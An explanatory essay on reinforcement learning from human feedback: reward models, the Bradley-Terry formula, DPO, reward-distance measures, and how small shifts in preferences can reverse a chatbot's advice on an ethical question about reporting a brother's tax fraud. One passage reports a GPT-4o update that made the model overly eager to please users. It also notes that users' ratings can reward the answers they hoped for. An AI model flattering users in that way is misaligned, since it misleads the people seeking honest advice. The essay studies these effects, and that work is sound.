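# How small shifts in learned preferences change AI behaviour on ethical questions

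## From human judgements to a model's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which answers are better. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training moves the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. On moral questions, a small change in the feedback can produce a large change in the answers. For example, a developer might change some of the comparisons or the weight of one source of ratings, and the model might then recommend the opposite course of action, although nobody set out to alter its moral advice.

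Arithmetic partly explains why small shifts in learned preferences can have large effects. In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) describe two models trained on the same comparisons. The models differ only in the probability they assign to people choosing one particular option over another, which is 0.9801 in one model and 0.9999 in the other. That difference of about two percentage points leads to very different predictions about a pair of options that was not in the data. One model predicts an even split, while the other predicts a near-certain choice, with a probability of 0.995 by the paper's formula (the paper prints 0.96). Getting from a predicted choice to a chatbot's answer involves further arithmetic.

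Inferring what people value from their choices, judgements or behaviour is called value learning. In Xu and Kankanhalli's account, a group's values determine how strongly its members favour each option, but nobody can observe those strengths directly. Researchers therefore ask people to choose between options and fit a model to the choices, using preferences between answers as a proxy for values.

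### A brother's tax fraud

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his brother has committed tax fraud and asks whether to report him. Answer A says to report the brother. Answer B says to speak to him privately instead. Answer C is dismissive and insulting.

A and B are both defensible. Someone who cares most about the law and fairness to other taxpayers will lean towards A, and someone who cares most about family loyalty will lean towards B, even if they agree on all the facts. The user's question is value-laden, meaning that informed people answer it differently because they weigh moral or political values differently. C is plainly bad, and people who disagree about A and B can agree on that.

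A preference probability is the chance that a rater, or a model of raters, picks one answer over another. A probability near 0.5 marks a close call, and one near 0 or 1 marks a strong preference. The same question can involve both. For example, the probability of picking answer A might be near 0.5 against answer B and close to 1 against answer C.

### Collecting the comparisons

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text, so it cannot yet take part in this process. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. It completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers first train such a model on carefully written questions and answers until it replies like an assistant.

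The model at this point, before reward training, usually becomes the reference policy. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer. Reward training penalises the model for departing from the reference policy.

Raters then see a prompt with two answers, typically both from this model, and pick the better one. Developers ask for comparisons partly because they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

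Some developers ask raters how much better the chosen answer is, for instance on a five-point scale, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to keep only which answer won. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of each preference in training, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements. When developers keep only the winner, a rater who slightly prefers A to B contributes as much as a rater who finds C appalling compared with A. The strength of a preference can then show only in how consistently raters make the same choice.

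However, raters seldom judge the same pair of answers often enough to measure a preference probability by counting their choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a given pair often has at most one rater. In practice, a model has to estimate the preference probability for A against B in the brother's case from comparisons of other, similar texts.

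Those other texts are biased in their own way, because users often write the prompts whose answers they rate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who are more likely than lay users to ask about niche topics and to prefer detailed replies full of jargon. Ratings of such replies therefore come mostly from people who like them, and a model fitted to those ratings may wrongly predict that a lay user would like them too.

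### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to give each answer a score, its reward. Developers usually make one out of a copy of the language model itself, adding a layer that outputs a single number for the whole answer. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of A and B, the Bradley-Terry model gives the preference probability as

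p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference r_A − r_B is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98, so each further unit of reward adds less to the probability. The gap can also be calculated from the probability p, because it equals the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which statisticians call the log-odds.

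If the scores in the brother's case were 2.0 for A, 1.8 for B and −2.0 for C, the formula would predict that raters choose A over B 55% of the time and A over C 98% of the time. A and B would be a near tie, meaning that their scores are almost equal.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If a rater picks A over C, the loss is only 0.02, because the scores above already made that choice very likely. If a rater picks B over A, the loss is 0.80, and the procedure makes a larger adjustment, raising B's score and lowering A's. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where these adjustments balance.

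Because the formula contains only the gap, adding 100 to the reward of every answer to the same prompt would change none of the predicted choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state formally that comparisons can identify differences in reward but not absolute rewards. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing on its own, and an answer with a reward of 2.0 to one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer with a reward of 1.0 to another.

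According to Lambert, most preference training of language models relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the strong assumption that a single hidden reward lies behind everyone's choices. When two raters choose differently between A and B, the formula treats the difference as chance, even where it reflects a real disagreement about family and law. This is one reason the learned reward is best thought of as a proxy for what people value.

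### From rewards to answers

A reward model only scores answers. To change what the chatbot writes, developers use those scores to train its language model. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats over a large collection of prompts.

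Pursuing the score without restraint would cause trouble, and Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of text that it saw in training, so a policy that moves far from such text earns scores that mean little. The policy might also collapse onto a single high-reward answer and lose all variety. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

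average reward − β × (divergence from the reference policy)

Divergence here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers the trained model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The penalty strength β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of divergence, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

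This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work. For any one prompt, the best policy gives each answer the probability

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward, and then rescales.

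To illustrate the calculation with the brother's case, suppose that A, B and C are the only possible answers, that the reference policy gives A and B with equal probability and C half as often, and that β is 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | exp(reward / β) | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report him | 0.40 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 2.96 | 0.547 |
| B: speak to him privately | 0.40 | 1.8 | 6.05 | 2.42 | 0.448 |
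| C: insult | 0.20 | −2.0 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

The probability of the insulting answer falls to almost zero. A and B split nearly all the probability 55 to 45, the same proportion in which the Bradley-Terry model predicts raters will choose between them. The two proportions need not match in general, but they do here because A and B started out equally likely and β is 1.

The reference policy also keeps its influence however long training lasts, because it is a multiplier in the solution. If it gives an answer zero probability, that answer stays at zero whatever its reward.

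Nobody can fill in such a table for a real model, because the possible answers are all the texts the model could write, and even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. Developers instead use reinforcement learning to move the model step by step towards the policy that the formula describes. Where the model ends up depends on the algorithm and on how long they run it.

### Training without a separate reward model

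Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same target in fewer steps. They rearranged the solution to express the reward of an answer through the policy, as β times the logarithm of π/π_ref plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term, which contains Z, cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The developer can then put the policy directly into the Bradley-Terry formula and train it on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. This requires no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training, and Lambert dates its wide adoption to the months after late 2023, when several successful open models used it. DPO still relies on the same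 assumption about how people choose, and it still uses a reference policy and a β.

### Where the feedback comes from now

RLHF is now only one part of how developers train a model after its initial training. Lambert lists it alongside training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for results a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. A computer cannot check the answer to an ethical question, such as whether someone should report his brother, so for these questions developers still depend on human judgement, or on a written statement of principles and a model that applies it.

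Paid human raters remain part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, also lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training material.

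AI models also rate responses alongside human raters. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document that sets out the values and behaviour the company hopes for and the reasons behind them. Claude uses this document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses, which the company can use to train later versions. A model applying the constitution could therefore rank answer A above answer B without any person having compared the two. The company could change this feedback by editing the constitution.

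Users supply a third kind of judgement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a process that starts from the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to teach models how to apply it. These ratings differ in form from comparisons because the user rates a single answer. They may also differ in substance, because a user may have a personal stake in the answer that a paid rater does not. For example, a user who asks whether he has to report his brother may already hope to hear that he does not, and his rating may reflect little more than whether he got that answer.

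Training combines these sources. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the model noticeably too eager to please. The post explains that OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. The company gives no figures for the weights.

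## What counts as a small change and a large effect

Suppose a developer changes the weight of one of those signals, and the reward model then scores the three answers about the brother's tax fraud differently. Whether a small change has had a large effect depends on how one measures the change and the effect. The table compares three possible changes to the original scores, which were 2.0 for reporting him (A), 1.8 for speaking to him privately (B) and −2.0 for the insult (C). The last column gives the regret, which is the value lost by optimising a proxy instead of the true standard. Here the original scores are the true standard, the changed scores are the proxy, and the chatbot always gives the highest-scoring answer.

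| Change to the scores | Largest change | Average change | Answers changed | New best answer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loses 0.11 and B gains 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 2 of 3 | B | 0.2 |
| C gains 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 of 3 | C | 4.0 |
| Every score doubles, then rises by 5 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 3 of 3 | A | 0 |

Doubling the scores and adding 5 changes the numbers most but does not change the answer. Raising the insult's score changes the fewest answers but does the most damage. Moving 0.11 from A to B reverses the advice, but the regret is only 0.2.

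### Measuring the change

The strictest measure is the largest error on any answer, usually written ε. A small ε rules out a serious error on any answer, even one nobody has read. But a language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to check them all.

Researchers can instead estimate the average error from a sample of answers, but the average may be low even when the sample includes a rare and serious mistake. If the insult's extra 4.5 points were the only error among 1,000 answers, the average error would be 0.0045, but a chatbot that picked the highest-scoring answer would still insult the user.

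Counting the answers on which two value functions disagree has the same weakness. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction with two switches. One of the four possible settings makes two trains collide. An AI agent values the other three exactly as people do but gives the collision the highest value, so it disagrees with people on a quarter of the settings. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, and if only the collision's value were wrong, the disagreement rate would be below one in a million. The agent would still choose the collision, which is why Cross and colleagues call such a value function catastrophic.

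A developer could also count how many of the raters' choices changed, but the effect of each change depends on how evenly the raters were split. Suppose that 55 of 100 raters pick A over B, and six of the 55 switch to B. The majority now favours B, although the log-odds move only from 0.20 to −0.04. If 98 of 100 raters pick A over C and six of them switch to C, most still prefer A, but the log-odds fall from 3.9 to 2.4. The six changed labels therefore move the reward gap much more for A and C, even though only A and B change order.

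Many real comparisons may be close. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. All ten scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute this partly to pairs of answers that differ only subtly. But some of the shortfall came from the models, because adding information such as an answer's length and toxicity raised the best score to 0.84.

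Percentage points can be misleading for strong preferences. Xu and Kankanhalli's two models gave one choice probabilities of 0.9801 and 0.9999, a difference of two percentage points but 5.3 in log-odds. A move from 0.50 to 0.52 is also two percentage points, but only 0.08 in log-odds. Since log-odds equal the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap changes about 66 times as much between the two models as it does in the move from 0.50 to 0.52. Xu and Kankanhalli's measure of instability, M-sensitivity, compares changes in probability, so the two moves count as equal inputs.

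### How advice can reverse at little cost

Moving 0.11 from A to B illustrates a general limit on regret. Let r be the true reward and r′ the proxy, and suppose they differ by at most ε on every answer. Let a be the best answer by r, and b the best by r′. The regret from choosing b is

r(a) − r(b) = [r(a) − r′(a)] + [r′(a) − r′(b)] + [r′(b) − r(b)] ≤ ε + 0 + ε = 2ε

The first and last brackets are each the error on one answer, so neither can exceed ε. The middle bracket cannot exceed zero, because b scores highest under r′. In the brother's case ε is 0.11, so the regret could not have exceeded 0.22.

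a and b can recommend opposite actions, since this derivation doesn't require them to be similar. The best answer is certain to stay the same only if it leads every other answer by more than 2ε.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives a related result for tasks with many steps, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. If no reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable value changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is ten times ε when γ is 0.9. But the best action can switch from one option to another after a tiny change in reward.

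How much a change in reward shifts the chatbot's answers depends on how the developer turns rewards into behaviour. If the chatbot always picks the answer with the highest reward, the change moves all its probability from A to B. If the developer instead trains it with a penalty strength β of 1, using the reference policy from the earlier example, the same change lowers the probability of A by only about five percentage points, from 0.547 to 0.493.

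The number of topics affected matters too. Suppose a change completely reverses a chatbot's advice on five ethical questions out of 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. Averaged over all 1,000 questions, the probability of a given answer has shifted by only half a percentage point. Users would hardly notice a shift of that size spread evenly across every question, but when it is concentrated in five, anyone who asks one of them gets the opposite advice.

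### When a near tie matters

Some reversals are harmless. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models partly on requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven about equally, and well above any wrong answer. If retraining made a chatbot say green instead of red, its answer would still be correct.

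Reporting the brother and speaking to him privately may also have almost equal rewards, but only the first is likely to involve the tax authorities. The reward gap reflects how often raters chose each answer, which may have little to do with the stakes for the people involved. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as chance, so it gives a gap of zero whether raters are evenly split between two strong convictions or all indifferent.

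The 2ε limit therefore guarantees only that the loss is small as measured by the rewards being compared. A person who cares deeply about family loyalty could see a switch from B to A as a serious loss, even if the average reward barely changed. The limit would protect that person only if the rewards were close to their own values on every answer.

### Reward functions that order policies alike

Doubling every score and adding 5 changes the average reward of every policy in the same way, so their ranking stays the same. Tasks with several steps allow another harmless change, called potential shaping. The designer assigns each situation a number, called its potential, then adds reward when the agent moves to a higher potential and subtracts reward when it moves to a lower one. With suitable discounting, these adjustments cancel over a whole task, apart from an amount fixed by the starting point,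 so the best policy stays the same even though many individual rewards have changed.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores such changes. The calculation first removes any potential shaping, then finds the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards over a sample of situations. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

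In the brother's case, with equal weight on each answer, the distance from the original scores is 0 after doubling them all and adding 5, 0.02 after moving 0.11 from A to B, and 0.99 after raising the insult's score by 4.5. These distances rise in the same order as the regret, but a distance as small as 0.02 does not indicate that the advice has reversed.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, provided the sample covers the situations that the trained policies will reach. They also built a reward function, Mirage, to show what can happen when the sample misses some of those situations. In a simulated maze, Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a larger reward than at the real goal. On data from random movement, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preference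 comparisons. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on the true reward, while agents trained on the learned reward scored −5.6. When they mixed random movement with an expert's routes, Mirage's distance from the true reward rose to 0.397, revealing the problem.

Broader samples can also cause problems, because EPIC's first stage can require scores for situations outside a reward model's training data, where those scores are inaccurate (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022).

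Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC because it does not limit regret as a share of the range between the best and worst achievable outcomes. Absolute differences can be misleading here. If one multiplies a reward function by a tiny positive number and by its negative, the two resulting functions differ very little on any answer, so the 2ε limit is also tiny. Yet they rank all policies in opposite orders, so the best policy by one is the worst by the other.

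STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances compare two reward functions after rescaling them and removing differences that don't affect how they rank policies. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies the same way. A small distance guarantees that regret is low relative to the range of possible returns. A large distance guarantees that some policy ranked higher under one function does badly under the other. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

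Neither group tested its distance on language models. Even in a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance was 0. They still ranked the reward functions correctly, but noise of that size would hide the small differences that matter for near ties.

Both distances are also unaffected by the scale of the rewards, which matters when β is fixed. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the trained policy as halving β. In the brother's case, it would change the split between A and B from 55:45 to 60:40, even though both distances would remain zero.

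### Accuracy as a predictor of behaviour

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a mistake on a near tie counts as much as a mistake on an obvious choice. Two reward models that are each 75% accurate could disagree on half the pairs if they had no mistakes in common.

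*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation in simulated training between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies that performed quite differently.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward among the answers a model is likely to give. If a reward model ranks those answers correctly but scores them almost equally, training is very slow. The researchers tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model to represent the true reward. They compressed that model's scores to create a second reward model, which ranked all answers correctly but scored them almost equally. Training with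 it raised the true reward more slowly than training with reward models that correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers.

After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the spread of rewards and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed reward model, which the researchers built to make their point. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because an inaccurate reward model may eventually lower the true reward.

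How much a difference in benchmark score matters also depends on how the reward model is used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from a language model, and the reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with β at 0.05. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different lineages, even if the reward model had a high score.

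More recent work has tried to find better measures than accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out reasons for their judgements. On one benchmark, accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.95 for a score that also considered the reasons. However, the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation harder to find. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weighted each mistake by how much it would harm training. This usually predicted performance better than ordinary accuracy, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

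These results give little guidance on value-laden questions. Malik and colleagues measured performance on tasks including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and they kept their safety questions conservative where users might disagree about the right response. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead tests reward models against individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores predict policy quality much better than other benchmarks do.

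For a near tie, calibration may be more informative than accuracy. A calibrated reward model's probabilities match how often raters make each choice. If 55% of raters prefer A to B, it should predict A with a probability of 0.55. A model that predicted 0.95 would be just as accurate, but its reward gap between A and B would be 2.9 instead of 0.2. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models tend to be accurate too, though not always. That comparison used RewardBench 2, where most questions have one correct answer, so it doesn't show how well reward models match a real split among raters.

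## How strong preferences make inferred ones unstable

A reward model can match raters' choices on every pair they compared and still be far off on a pair they never saw. Suppose raters have compared reporting the brother (A) with the insult (C), and speaking to him privately (B) with the insult, but not A with B. The reward model will still predict a preference between A and B, because it has a score for each. Xu and Kankanhalli studied how far this prediction moves when the learned preferences between A and C and between B and C change slightly.

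### Computing a preference that nobody expressed

The reward gap between A and B can be worked out through any third answer:

r_A − r_B = (r_A − r_C) − (r_B − r_C)

Since each gap equals the log-odds of a choice, the log-odds of A over B are the log-odds of A over C minus the log-odds of B over C. Writing p for the probability of A over C and q for the probability of B over C, and converting back to probabilities, gives

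p(A over B) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose raters choose B over C 98% of the time, so q is 0.98 and its log-odds are 3.89. The table shows the model's predictions for three values of p.

| A over C | Log-odds of A over C | Log-odds of A over B | Predicted A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 3.90 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 5.32 | 0.995 |

In Xu and Kankanhalli's version of this example, the rate in the training data is 0.99. They suggest that randomness in training or different settings could move the learned value to 0.9801 or 0.9999. The paper prints the last prediction as 0.96, but their conference poster has 0.9951, which is consistent with the formula.

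### How steep the relationship can get

The derivative of the formula gives the rate at which A over B changes as A over C changes:

slope = q(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]²

With q at 0.98, the slope is 12.8 when p is 0.9801, 22.4 when p is 0.99 and 48.5 when p is 0.9999. When p is around 0.99, raising the probability of preferring A to C by 0.1 percentage points therefore raises the probability of preferring A to B by more than two percentage points.

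Xu and Kankanhalli call a predicted preference M-sensitive to another preference wherever the size of the slope exceeds M. They focus on values of M above 1, where the prediction changes faster than its input. In the brother's case, with q at 0.98, the slope passes 1 when p reaches 0.875 and passes 10 when p reaches 0.975. If raters were evenly split between B and C, the slope would be 1 for every p, and the model would predict the same preference for A over B as for A over C.

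The inferred preference between A and B is highly sensitive to small changes in the preferences involving C only if A and B are both far better than C or both far worse. If raters strongly preferred A to C and C to B, the model would predict a preference for A over B with near certainty, and small changes would hardly affect that prediction. A value-laden question with two defensible answers and one terrible one fits this condition well.

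The slope can exceed any chosen M if p and q are close enough to 1. As p approaches 1, the slope approaches q/(1 − q), which is 49 when q is 0.98 and 999 when q is 0.999. Xu and Kankanhalli prove a version of this for the wider class of models in which the preference probability depends only on the gap between two scores, rises smoothly with that gap, treats the two options symmetrically, and approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes.

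Such a curve has to flatten near 0 and 1, where a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in the gap. If A and B are nearly equal, that same change in the gap falls on the steep middle of the curve and produces a large change in probability.

The theorem as worded is slightly stronger than what its proof establishes. As worded, one fixed preference between B and C can make the slope exceed M for every sufficiently strong preference for A over C. The proof uses a separate preference between B and C for each strength of preference for A over C, so it establishes only that arbitrarily steep points exist. The stronger statement also holds for the Bradley-Terry model, as the limit of q/(1 − q) shows.

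### Training language models on strong preferences

A chatbot is a policy, not a preference model, so Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether language models trained on strong preferences would show similar jumps. They used DPO to train the models on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. Each training example paired a question, such as whether the model would rather have a dog or a cat, with a chosen answer favouring one animal and a rejected answer favouring the other.

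In one set of datasets, dogs were preferred to cats in 99% of the examples comparing the two. The share of cat-bird comparisons in which cats were preferred varied across the datasets from 0 to 100%, in steps of five percentage points. No example compared dogs with birds. The researchers repeated this for all six orderings of the animals. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, three times on each dataset with different random seeds, then asked each trained model 200 times which animal it preferred.

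Comparatively small changes in the training data took Llama from almost never favouring one animal in the missing pair to almost always favouring it. A second model, Zephyr-7B-alpha, behaved similarly. As a control, the researchers retrained Llama on datasets in which the first pair was evenly split. The preference on the missing pair then tended to change in proportion to the preference on the varied pair, as the formula predicts.

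However, some of the jumps fell outside the region where the formula is steep. If a trained model reproduced the proportions in its dataset exactly, the slope would exceed 1 only when cats beat birds in fewer than about 9% of examples, which covers two of the 21 settings. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that existing biases in the language models or optimisation difficulties might explain the large swings at other settings. Another candidate is the DPO penalty strength, β, which was 0.1, low enough for a modest reward gap to produce lopsided answers.

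The measurements were also coarse where precision mattered most, because two hundred answers are too few to tell a learned preference of 0.999 from one of 0.9999. The experiment shows that training can produce such jumps, but it had no ethical content, so it doesn't show how often they occur in moral advice.

### How often reward models express strong preferences

The researchers set the strong preferences in that experiment by hand. To judge how often the problem might arise elsewhere, Xu and Kankanhalli calculated the share of all combinations of p and q for which the slope exceeds M:

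½ ln[(M − 1)/(M + 1)] + (1/(2√M)) ln[(√M + 1)/(√M − 1)]

This comes to 7.4% for a slope above 2 and 0.3% for a slope above 10. These would be the chances of a steep slope if every combination were equally likely, but real reward models may produce far more probabilities near 0 and 1.

Xu and Kankanhalli ran two public reward models on 8,552 comparisons from the HH-RLHF test set. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia gave the human rater's choice a probability of 0.99 or more in 1,795 cases, or 21%. A smaller model from the OpenAssistant project did so in only 167, or 2%. Both models scored the same comparisons, so the tenfold difference comes from the models themselves.

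The difference may be partly due to how widely each model spreads its scores. Xu and Kankanhalli show that if scores follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 or less, the preference probabilities cluster around 0.5. With a larger variance, they form two clusters, which move towards 0 and 1 as the variance grows.

The Nvidia model's strong predictions were also often wrong about these raters. In 1,184 cases, it gave the rater's choice a probability below 0.05. The published counts imply that when the model gave one answer a probability above 0.95, the rater had picked the other at least 26% of the time. A calibrated model would be wrong in fewer than 5% of such cases. Many of these strong preferences therefore reflect the model's overconfidence rather than agreement among raters.

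Xu and Kankanhalli also ran a test that did have ethical content, using an HH-RLHF conversation in which a user asks for a poison that would make someone ill without killing them. They took a reply that asked why the user wanted to know, and added a sentence expressing reluctance to answer. The Nvidia model's preference for this reply over a detailed harmful one fell only from 0.9993 to 0.9820, but its preference for it over a shorter harmful one fell from 0.9526 to 0.4378, so the shorter harmful reply now scored higher.

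This result is troubling for the reward model, but it does not involve an inferred preference, because the model scored every reply directly. The added sentence lowered the reply's score by about 3.3. This reduced both gaps by the same amount, which was a small percentage of the larger gap and a large percentage of the smaller one.

### Whether anything is amplified

The same objection applies to the calculation about the brother. When the probability of A over C moves from 0.9801 to 0.9999, its log-odds rise by 5.3, and the log-odds of A over B rise by the same amount. In log-odds, the slope is always 1. Raters choose the insult over A about once in 50 comparisons at 0.9801 and once in 10,000 at 0.9999. A critic could reasonably call that a large change in what the model has learned, and say that the prediction about A and B merely follows from it.

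The objection is algebraically correct. But developers observe choices, not log-odds, and they can learn very little from a limited number of choices about how close a probability is to 1.

Suppose A and B are equally good, and raters choose each over C 98% of the time. The reward model has already learned the correct rate for B, and developers now collect 100 comparisons of A with C. The next table shows the probability of each result and how often the model would then predict that raters choose A over B.

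| Times raters pick C over A | Chance of this result | Fitted A over C | Predicted A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 0.95 or less | 0.28 or less |

The model makes the correct prediction, 0.50, in about a quarter of cases. If one rater chooses differently, the prediction becomes 0.67 or 0.40. In the 13% of cases where no rater picks the insult, the fitted reward gap has no upper limit, because increasing it always makes the recorded choices slightly more probable.

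The amplification happens when a reward gap is inferred from a handful of choices, and more data reduces it. If the true rate is 0.98, there is only a 0.2% chance that raters never choose the insult in 300 comparisons, so a few hundred comparisons would usually be enough to tell 0.98 from 0.9999. Telling 0.999 from 0.9999 would take thousands. Few pairs of answers have more than one rater, so a real reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs, which helps only to the extent that those pairs are alike.

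Training gives extra weight to choices to which the model assigns a low probability. If the model predicts A over C with probability 0.98, a rater who picks C shifts the scores 49 times as much as a rater who picks A, so one careless choice of C can cancel 49 careful choices of A. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on noisy preference data, points out that the same weighting in DPO can amplify the effect of a wrong label.

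*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that DPO's fitted reward gap can tend to infinity whatever the value of β, which sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. In practice, training stops long before that, so the size of the gap depends partly on how long the developer trains.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A study of chatbot rankings gives a real example of how much a few surprising choices can affect the results. On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask two language models a question and vote for the better answer. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with a score for each language model rather than each answer.

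In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (presented at ICLR 2026), Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They estimated how much each vote affected the difference between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

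In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a much lower-ranked model on a programming question. When the researchers showed the answers to GPT-5.1, a later model, it rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better each time. According to MIT News, many of the influential votes may have been user errors.

The two leaders were almost tied, which made them easy to swap. After the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader meant removing 38 more votes. They also had to choose those votes carefully. When they removed 1% of votes at random, nearly 600, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, was much more stable, and changing its leader meant removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

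Chatbot Arena ranks whole models on all kinds of questions, so this result is not direct evidence about moral advice. But surprising choices would affect a reward model fitted with the same formula in the same way. If reporting the brother and speaking to him privately were nearly tied, two surprising votes for the insult could decide which ranked higher.

### Softening strong preferences

Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers can either let a model learn strong preferences and accept that its inferred ones will be less stable, or weaken the strong preferences to make the model more robust.

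One way to weaken strong preferences is label smoothing, which treats every recorded choice as though it had a small, fixed chance of being wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes conservative DPO, which applies label smoothing to DPO. The conservative DPO loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss with the rater's choice reversed.

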